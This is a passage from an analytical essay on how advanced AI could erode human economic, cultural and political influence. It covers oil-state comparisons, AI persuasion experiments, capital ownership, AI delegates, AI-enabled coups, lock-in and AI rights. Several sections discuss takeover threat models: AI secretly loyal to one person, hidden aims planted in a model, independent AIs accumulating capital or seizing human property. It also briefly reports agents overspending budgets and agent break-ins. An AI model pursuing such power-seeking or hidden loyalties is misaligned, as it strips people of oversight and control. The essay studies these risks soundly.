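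This is the weakest of the three cases, because the audience would still be human. French aristocrats read Voltaire although he mocked them, partly because few of their flatterers wrote as well. If AI could write brilliantly for every side, readers could choose the side they liked without giving up quality, which would give audiences more influence. But culture also shapes what audiences like. Human publishers already produce clickbait that many readers wish they hadn't opened, and companies whose AI can write nonstop would have the same reason to produce it.

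### How one loss leads to another

People might try to protect their jobs by voting for laws against replacing workers with AI. Companies that profit from AI have reason to lobby against them and to pay for campaigns that make replacement seem normal. If they succeed, they earn more and can spend more on the next campaign. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could rely on the state and culture to make up for what they lose in the economy.

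A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI directly removes d points of people's influence in each of the three domains, and every point lost in one domain costs k more points in each of the other two. If x is the total loss in each domain, then

x = d + 2kx, so x = d/(1 − 2k).

If d is 10 and k is 0.2, people lose about 17 points in each domain. If k is 0.4, they lose 50. If k is 0.5 or more, the losses reinforce one another until people have no influence left.

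But k could also be negative. If people who lose their jobs organise and win new political rights, k might be −0.2, and the loss in each domain would be about 7 points. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, he writes, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, some of it before AI can do most jobs, because people react to what they think is coming. Depositors who believe their bank will fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI.

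Jedlička is right that the scenario lacks opposition, and the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" showed that people can organise early. But for most opponents, the way to apply pressure is to withhold their work. A strike by customer-service staff is much more effective before their employer can replace them. So opposition might keep k low if it came in time, but have little effect later.

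Nobody has measured k, and views of the danger differ widely. Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome if nothing worse happens first. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores a related outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats it as a tail risk, an extreme outcome that is not the most likely one, and says AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

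### The comparison with oil

Governments funded by oil or minerals already need their people's work less than other governments do. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these states as a warning about AI. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Oil weakens the first reason, since a state can pump it with few workers and has little to gain from educating the rest. AI could weaken it much more. It won't run out as oil does, and it could also replace the people who guard and administer the state.

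Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies as heavily as these two depend on oil, the "intelligence curse" would be taking effect.

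Researchers disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that the more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be. But many oil states were autocracies before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some starting in 1800, and reported in 2011 that rising resource income did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the late 1970s, after governments had taken over oil fields from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profits.

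That reply fits the intelligence curse well, because oil would matter only once the money reached the government. It also means the best evidence for the comparison covers just a few decades.

Established democracies seem safer. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. By 2025 it had saved more than $1.7 trillion for its citizens, over $300,000 per person. Most rich countries would enter an AI economy with institutions more like Norway's than Saudi Arabia's.

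Autocracies differ a great deal too. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths per 1,000 live births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, is wrong to put Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

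Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan fought a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s, which gave him reason to win people over with clinics and schools. The state didn't need their taxes, but it treated them better because they were dangerous. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would work against a government with advanced AI, because it could detect plots early and send drones against rebels. They add that a ruler who gives way to a threat may take everything back once it has passed.

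People can also live well without having much influence. Qatari citizens make up roughly a tenth of Qatar's population, and foreigners do nearly all the work in private companies. The state gives its citizens free health care and education, and gives many of them comfortable government jobs. Citizens elected most of an advisory council for the first time in 2021, but a referendum in 2024 ended those elections. A society that didn't need some people's work could treat them the same way, and their lack of influence wouldn't show up in surveys of living standards.

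The comparison with oil states is most useful for showing that losing the first kind of leverage, money, doesn't determine what happens to people. A democratic constitution or a credible threat can take its place. But oil states can't show how well either would work if a government needed nobody, because their governments still need people. Norway relies on Norwegian soldiers and tax inspectors, and even the president of Equatorial Guinea needs loyal guards.

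### Could AI advisers protect people?

Many critics of the argument expect AI to give people enough warning before they lose power. Shareholders could ask an AI adviser whether a new company structure would leave them powerless, and voters could ask the same about a law. If the AI were aligned, it would tell them the truth. Nobody would have to act for the common good, because each person would have a selfish reason to avoid losing power.

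*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. On this view, AI that was better in all these respects could increase people's effective control over what happens, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake.

Delegating decisions is different from losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have no realistic way to get their influence back. A town that lets AI run its water supply is not permanently disempowered if it can still overrule the system, replace it, or go back to human engineers. It gets closer to permanent disempowerment as the engineers retire and nobody learns their job.

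Defenders of the original argument think competition would make caution too expensive. Imagine two groups, each with an equally capable AI. The first tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The second does the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. If this condition makes the second group's resources grow by a factor 2% smaller each week, then after a year it has

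0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35,

or about a third of what the first group has. Its members may understand perfectly well what is happening, and their AI advisers may have warned them in the first week.

The critics reply that a group can let AI make every decision and still decide how to spend the profits, so it may have to give up very little to stay in charge in the sense that matters. This is a good reply for people who own a share of the profits, if their legal claim to the money survives, but it is much weaker for people who own nothing. If Maria, the nurse, has an adviser who warns her that her clinic is about to replace her, the clinic still won't need her.

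Advice also doesn't solve problems that people can only solve together. A voter who learns from an AI that a law will weaken voters still has only one vote. If good advice reached everyone in time, it could unite a majority against the law before it passed. But a government that no longer needed its citizens might not give them that chance.

### Rights without bargaining power

Another objection is that people would keep their legal rights even if nobody needed their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI systems operate through a special kind of company, so that courts can hold someone responsible for what the systems do. It accepts that AI may come to control a large part of the economy, but relies on politics to protect people, who will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

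Pensioners are good evidence that people can have political influence without being needed as workers. Most no longer work, and they receive far more from the state in pensions and health care than they pay in income tax, yet politicians are afraid to upset them. In 2024 the British government stopped winter fuel payments to most pensioners in England and Wales, but after a public outcry it restored them to about three-quarters of pensioners the next year. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American state pension, helped make older people unusually active in politics by giving them income, free time and a benefit to defend. If so, public payments to people who don't work could strengthen their political influence.

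But pensioners live in countries that still need workers. Their children and grandchildren pay taxes and serve in the army, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day. Pensioners would be in a different position if nobody else worked either. They also show how much people without work depend on the law, since a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to fall back on, while a 40-year-old who loses her savings can still earn.

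A right can also outlast the influence behind it. The British monarch can still legally refuse to approve an act of Parliament, but none has done so since 1708. Sceptics point out that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that many of his own officers supported. To these sceptics, this history suggests that people with formal power give it up only when forced, so humanity would notice a comparable loss.

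Both sides can use this example, because each king lost when people he depended on turned against him. Voters, by contrast, keep their influence today because the people who count votes and enforce the result mostly believe they should do so. Legal rights could probably long outlast the economic need for people, provided that humans held those posts or could dismiss whatever replaced them. The claim in *How to Count AIs* that people will keep the power to vote is therefore plausible, but the vote will protect them only if governments still have to accept the result.

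### What the jobs figures measure

If employers already need people less, some of the first signs should appear among workers just starting out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

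Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no general effect in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and found that chatbots had changed neither by more than about 1% on average. This is compatible with the fall in young people's employment, since an employer can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. That fall may also have other causes, such as the end of a hiring boom in the technology industry.

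The share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025, according to the Census Bureau's regular survey. The survey counts a firm as a user whether it has replaced a whole department with AI or only uses a chatbot to edit letters.

All these figures concern jobs and business methods. None of the three sources measures whether young workers have lost influence, such as whether employers have become less willing to meet their demands or governments have begun to neglect them. Strike outcomes and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages would measure this more directly.

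Employment can stay high while people's influence at work falls. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in such a team mostly accept the AI's suggestions, even those that don't reflect their values, the team will still win business as long as it is more efficient than people working without AI. Its members would have jobs, but their own judgement would have little effect on what the team produced.

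### AI against expert persuaders

People also have influence because others need them to change minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do this better than skilled people. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

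The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to research them. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

| Human persuaders | Gain in agreement over the control group (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
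| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It narrowed the gap a little, but the improvement was so small that it could have been chance. The AI normally wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The coached debaters matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a similar length and speed.

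The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 with the limits. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. On this evidence, persuasion favours whoever can produce the most material, whereas Christiano feared it would favour some goals over others.

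In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. When participants were asked again for a donation after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders showed a lasting effect. The participants were also paid to read long messages from a stranger, which most voters would not read.

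The experiments directly measure opinions and small gifts. A change in opinion affects the future only if it changes a vote or some other decision, and an effect that shrinks by six-sevenths within a year matters mainly when the decision comes soon after the persuasion. Even then, the influence goes to whoever gives the AI its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could favour rich campaigns and the companies that build AI, but also say cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals.

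The results bear more directly on the influence of the people who do the persuading. A candidate who relies on 500 volunteers has to keep them willing to knock on doors, and many will stay home if the candidate abandons something they care about. If AI does their work as well or better, the candidate no longer needs them. The volunteers would still have their votes, but each may have had more influence on the candidate's policies by volunteering than by voting.

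## What could preserve individual influence after advanced AI, for people now and later?

A campaign volunteer who loses her role to AI still has a vote, and she may own shares in the company that built the AI. Researchers who expect advanced AI have looked for similar kinds of influence that people could keep even if nobody needed their work. They have proposed that people own part of the AI economy, have AI delegates act for them, hold political rights that someone will enforce, and protect themselves with technology that makes attacks difficult. Some of these measures would also help people born later, but others could make it harder for them to change anything.

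### Owning part of the AI economy

Wages make up most of the income in rich countries. The owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour, have usually received 20% to 40%. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect the owners' share to approach 100% once machines can do all the work.

They compare capital to water in a desert. If the owners of the oases keep digging new ones, water becomes so cheap that the owners earn less in total and everyone else gains. Adding machines has likewise raised wages, because machines need people to operate them, and a third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands. Robots that needed no operator would stay useful however many were built, and the income would go to their owners.

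Rudolf Laine's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) adds that money would buy results more reliably than it does now. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000 and started his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, but SpaceX got far ahead. Laine thinks great talent is hard to buy because it is hard to recognise and because talented people often care about something other than money. But anyone who could afford the computers could run copies of the best AI, so people who start with nothing would lose their usual way of overtaking the rich. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander sets out the argument that if everyone also had equally good AI investment advisers, everyone's wealth would grow at the same rate and nobody's share would change.

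Laine mainly fears a static society, where children live in their parents' shadow and important people owe their position to something a relative did before advanced AI. He worries less about poverty. He calculates that once American billionaires' wealth had doubled about 16 times, giving 1% of it to people abroad could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for everyone on Earth.

Most people would enter such a society with very little. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% hold 54% of the public company shares that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Housing makes up about half of the poorer group's wealth, and it doesn't help a robot factory produce anything.

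Even a family with a good holding can lose its share by living on it. If the holding grows at a rate g and the economy at a rate n, then

share kept after t years = ((1 + g)/(1 + n))^t.

Suppose the economy grows at 5% a year and Maria's savings also earn 5%, but her family spends a fifth of the return, so the savings grow at 4%. After a century,

(1.04/1.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.38.

The family is about 50 times richer but has only 38% of its original share. If AI raised both growth and returns to 50% a year and the family still spent a fifth of its returns, it would keep about 0.1% of its original share. Trammell and Patel therefore expect nearly everything to end up with those who start out richest, save the most and invest for the long run.

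### Would the owners keep it?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the blogger Beren (2024) doubts that today's owners of capital would keep their position, even in peacetime. European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling the political system. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players, even in many countries where nobody overthrew them. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and most of it went to newcomers. Buying a share of everything would have protected the landowners, but even today no investor can buy a share of every start-up.

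If established owners let newcomers keep 1% of the economy's wealth in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls to 0.99ⁿ after n rounds, or 37% after 100. Beren guesses that established owners today capture less than half of new value. If the original owners' share halved each round, it would be less than 1% after seven. Owners also don't fully control what they own, because managers know more about the business than they do, and AI managers would know even more.

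Beren disagrees with Trammell and Patel mainly about who the newcomers would be. Beren imagines independent AI systems that build up their own capital. Trammell and Patel expect future AI entrepreneurs to be capital that people own and pass on to their heirs, so new fortunes would go to existing owners. If they are right, the landowners are a poor comparison. Much therefore depends on whether the law lets AI systems own things, and whether anyone can enforce that law.

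Somebody might also take the property by force. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, points out that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that others will respect private claims forever and on any scale, even claims to whole galaxies. A commenter under *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* fears that some owners could make law and finance so complicated that others would lose their holdings by due process.

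Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even AIs with no use for people would have reason to leave human property alone if the AIs owned property too. He gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, but he thinks they refrain mainly because owners everywhere would then fear being next. AIs might have the same fear because newer models could make them obsolete too, a possibility discussed in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

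Assadi accepts that this protection fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it needs no partners, if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rules, or if they agree to respect only one another's property. He estimates a 5–10% chance of a runaway acceleration in AI software, which could produce a single dominant AI.

Assadi's own historical examples suggest that property can be safe for some owners and not for others. The United States drove the Cherokees off their land in the 1830s, and white Americans still trusted their own title deeds. He replies that the removal hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped believing American promises and fought harder. That gives AIs a reason to hesitate before seizing people's property, but a much weaker one than the risk of economic collapse.

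### Who would hold the shares

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control over capital they would give citizens.

| Proposal | What citizens could control |
|---|---|
| Gifts from rich owners | Nothing |
| Basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| State investment fund | Their votes, with the state also acting as a shareholder |
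| Basic capital | Shares of their own, with dividends and perhaps voting rights |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment that each owner could shut down |

The last proposal would let people stop machines the way strikers stop work. Trammell and Ho admit it sounds cartoonish, but use it to show how far control could go. They also think the case against a basic income may be too pessimistic, noting that pensioners and disabled people already receive support.

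Larger schemes would need taxes on capital, but owners can move capital abroad. If capital earns 5% a year, owners who send all new investment to a low-tax country would have twice as much there as at home after around a decade. If it earns 100% a year, this would take no more than a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries would have to agree on such taxes, and that agreement would become harder when it mattered most.

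So far the schemes are small. Alaska's oil fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. A US law passed that year offers $1,000 in a stock-market account to children born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by a child's 18th birthday, which would help but not replace a wage.

### Delegates that bargain and vote

People don't use much of the influence they already have because using it takes time. Suppose a factory's noise costs each of 10,000 residents $20 a year, and a $50,000 barrier would stop it for ten years. Each resident would gain by paying $5, but nobody would spend a weekend collecting the money. Personal AI delegates that knew what their owners wanted could find the deal in minutes. They could also read every planning notice, vote their owners' shares and prepare a ballot for each owner to approve.

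Delegates would make it easier for residents to negotiate, but a resident could still tell hers to refuse to pay and enjoy the quiet for free. Conditional pledges would help, since each delegate could promise $5 on condition that 9,999 others did the same. But a single resident could then block the deal by refusing, so the delegates would have to require slightly fewer pledges of slightly more money each.

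The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving every citizen a software agent that votes on laws as the citizen would. In a 2024 study, he and two colleagues trained language models on Brazilians' choices among policies from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. The models predicted a person's other choices better than assuming they would back everything their own side proposed. This was not a very demanding test, because Brazilian voters can disagree with their candidate on many policies.

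A delegate can also transfer influence to whoever builds it. The earlier election had a million voters and an expected tie, and the forecast had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If 5% of the voters let delegates built on one model choose for them, a person who could steer that model would decide the election about 81% of the time, compared with once in 50,000 times for an ordinary voter. Delegates that acted only on explicit instructions would be safer but would save their owners less work. Wei Dai raised much the same difficulty about AI that defers to its user.

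Better AI delegates would also give an advantage to the people who could afford them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, describes language models bargaining with one another as buyers and sellers. Stronger models got better deals, and some buyers' agents went over budget. In a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built the same year, agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more from responding quickly than from offering higher quality.

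Companies now sell AI agents that shop and answer messages, but no country lets software cast a citizen's ballot. A law could require agents that bargain for people to put their owners' interests first, as lawyers must with their clients. It would be hard to enforce, because an owner who can't understand the bargaining can't easily tell when her agent has acted against her interests. Even a perfectly loyal agent can bargain only with its owner's money, vote and consent.

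### Rights that someone will enforce

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if human labour were no longer needed, because power can also come from the ability to destroy things. They suggest deliberately keeping this ability widespread, though preferably not strong enough to cripple the world. They compare this to people having to start going to the gym once they stopped doing physical work.

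One of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment argument objected in a comment under their essay that weapons such as engineered viruses endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. Such weapons would also give the state a reason to want fewer people or to confine them. The objection is convincing about viruses. A right to switch off machines would avoid the danger to people, but a government might still try to take the switches away.

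Laine concludes that people should secure their rights while they still have leverage. He estimates that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, so most people would first have to win these rights.

Even established rights could fail if a small group no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like an unpopular policy, a coup gets riskier with every person it needs. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

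0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, there is an 82% chance that none of them refuses, assuming each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. In reality, one person's refusal encourages others to refuse, but that protection also disappears when machines replace people.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company might replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them alone. Someone might secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that a government or army later adopts. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

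The proposed safeguards are meant to make AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, as reluctant soldiers and officials have done. Developers and governments would agree on rules requiring this and build the systems to follow them. Independent auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with them. No single official would command all military AI, and legislatures and courts would have access to AI as capable as the executive's. These rules are easiest to agree on early, while few people expect to be in a position to break them.

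In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic already instructs its Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. But a company can change its own rules, and outsiders need a way to check that a model follows them. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers, four teams tried to find an aim that their colleagues had hidden in a model. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only chat with the model and couldn't see its training data or inner workings, failed.

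A refusal by one supplier may not be enough either, because, as with the engineer who designs a gambling machine, it changes the result only if a replacement would behave differently. In February 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

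### Technology that favours the defender

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make people harder to attack. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called for "d/acc", which means speeding up technology that is defensive, decentralised and democratic. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains helped small communities govern themselves for centuries, and suggested that technology could give other people the same protection. His examples include cleaning indoor air to protect against pandemics, software with mathematical proofs of its security, and tools that help readers judge whether a claim is true.

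Defence of this kind doesn't have to be perfect. If breaking into a phone costs a government $1,000, spying on a million people costs $1 billion, and it will probably spy on only a few of them. If AI reduces the cost to $1 per phone, it can spy on all of them for $1 million. Better security that raised the cost back to $1,000 would protect most people, because spying on them isn't worth that much to the government.

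Buterin's approach corresponds to the strong defensive advantage in Assadi's account of how humanity might choose its future, and it has a similar weakness. Defences protect whoever is behind them, so a violent sect or a local tyrant would also be harder to stop. Defences may also arrive too late. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted that the world might need stronger measures if AI advanced very quickly. He suggested legal liability and, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

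Events in 2026 gave some support to both the hope and the worry. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. The early access was defensive but hardly decentralised, because one company chose who got the protection. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents followed three months later.

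### How AI could make lock-in possible

A regime that nobody could attack might also last much longer than any regime so far. Regimes change when dictators die, when heirs disagree with them, and when officials reinterpret old rules. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove all these causes of change. An institution that ran on such AI and had enough power to stop every rival could pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

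Part of the argument concerns copying. Suppose nine data centres each hold a file of 10 trillion bits that records an AI and its goals. Once a year they compare copies and restore every bit to the majority's version. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year, an error survives only when at least five of the nine copies fail together. For any one bit, the chance of this is

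126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ a year,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five copies out of nine. Over a billion years, the chance of losing even one bit of the file is about one in a million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which a fault in their shared software would not allow.

Assadi notes that a book can also last, but only as a rough record of what its author wanted. AI could keep a far more detailed record and respond intelligently to threats against it. If its goals began to drift, its operators could reset it to an earlier state. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that the institution could restart an old copy when a new question came up and ask what it would have wanted. These copies could answer questions about cases no one had imagined, which a constitution's founders can't do.

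William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that effects can last without a single world regime. People might live for a very long time, or design new minds to share their values. Groups that had settled different star systems might be almost impossible to conquer, so each could keep its values while disagreeing with the others, and the way they had first divided space would continue to matter. In the earlier model of how effects fade, all this would bring r, the yearly rate at which something undoes an effect, very close to zero.

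The case that storage would be reliable is stronger than the case that anyone would get to use it this way. A group would first have to gain a secure position and give its AI goals that the group really wanted to keep. Any mistakes in those goals would also be preserved.

### What the living would leave to their successors

C. S. Lewis warned of such power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. He extended this argument to generations, saying that each one limits its successors by shaping the world they inherit and resists its predecessors by changing what they left. He concluded that a generation able to design its descendants would leave them weaker, however good their machines were.

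Within that generation, Lewis expected a few planners to make the decisions for everyone. He compared the older kind of education to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He also doubted that the planners would be free, because they would have rejected traditional morality as just another thing to engineer and would have only their own impulses to guide them. That last step is the weakest, since planners could sincerely believe in a traditional morality, but even then their successors would have no more say.

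Later generations can lose influence even if nobody tries to shape them. Suppose the world has 8 billion people, no one dies any more, and 80 million are born each year. After a century, the original people would still have half the votes. With today's lifespans, they would have almost none. Wealth would change hands even more slowly. Young people now save part of their wages and gradually replace the old as owners, but Trammell and Patel point out that this would stop if wages no longer brought in much. Newcomers would then own whatever older people chose to give them. Owners could also set up trusts that forbade their heirs to spend the money quickly, and AI might enforce the terms more strictly than any human trustee. A personal delegate could keep investing and bargaining after its owner's death.

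Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every law should expire after that. Madison replied that the living owe something for the improvements the dead leave them. He expected that if all laws ended together, property would lose its value as the date approached and factions would fight over what came next. He thought that people who didn't repeal a law could usually be taken to agree to it.

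Madison's answer depends on later people being able to repeal the law. Under lock-in, they could not change the rules even if they wanted to, so their silence would not show consent. The best argument for letting them decide is that they will probably know more. If the voters of 1789 had been able to fix their values forever, most Americans would still have no vote and many would be slaves. People in 2026 have little reason to think they are the first to have made no comparable mistake.

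But later people can make terrible choices too. Many countries' constitutions ban slavery, and few of their citizens resent their ancestors for making it hard to bring back. If people alive now refused to influence later generations' values, competition, advertising and the AI systems those generations grew up with would shape those values instead, which could lead to an evolutionary future.

A more modest aim would be to keep later people able to choose, for example by protecting free elections and banning permanent rule. This would still bind them somewhat, since they couldn't vote to make someone dictator for life, but it would leave most questions open and let them amend the rules as they learned more. For wealth, Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every baby. People have decided before that the dead should have less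 control over property. Most Western countries long ago abolished the fee tail, a legal device that kept land in one family for generations.

### Should AI systems count too?

Future actors may include AI systems, and writers disagree about whether those systems should have any influence of their own. Beren wants humanity to keep a monopoly on long-term planning and to prevent populations of AI systems that can copy and support themselves. On this view, people could still use AI for almost any particular task, but they might never regain their influence once independent AI systems held a growing share of the economy.

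A commenter under a copy of Beren's essay takes the opposite view and compares AI systems with human children, who also take over from their makers. The commenter argues that the 18th-century aristocracy could in theory have tried to keep its power by stopping the Industrial Revolution. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* likewise imagines a peaceful change in which people and AIs share power for the benefit of both. The comparison with children assumes that AI systems have interests that matter morally, and nobody yet knows how to establish whether they do.

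Other arguments for AI rights are about human safety. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. People and AIs could then make many small deals, and both would lose more from a war than they gained. *Consider granting AIs freedom* also argues that legal freedom would remove a motive for rebellion. Assadi makes a similar point about slave revolts, but notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour. If AI can do almost everything more cheaply, people may have little to sell.

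If each AI could vote, copying one would create more votes, though it wouldn't create more property. In a town of 1,000 voters, a company could run 10,000 copies of one AI and win every election. Shulman and Bostrom discuss this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Limiting each family of copies to one vote would help, but developers could get around the limit by making each copy slightly different. Developers also choose much of what an AI wants, so giving it a vote might in effect give its developer an extra vote.

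Lewis's argument applies more directly to AI systems than to any human generation so far, since people train them to want particular things. If AI systems have interests, a permanent human monopoly on power would do to them what Lewis feared one generation would do to all the others. If they don't, giving them power would take influence from people without giving it to anyone who could care how it was used. Contract and property rights that a legislature could later withdraw might be a reasonable compromise for now, although AI systems that became rich might be able to prevent the withdrawal.
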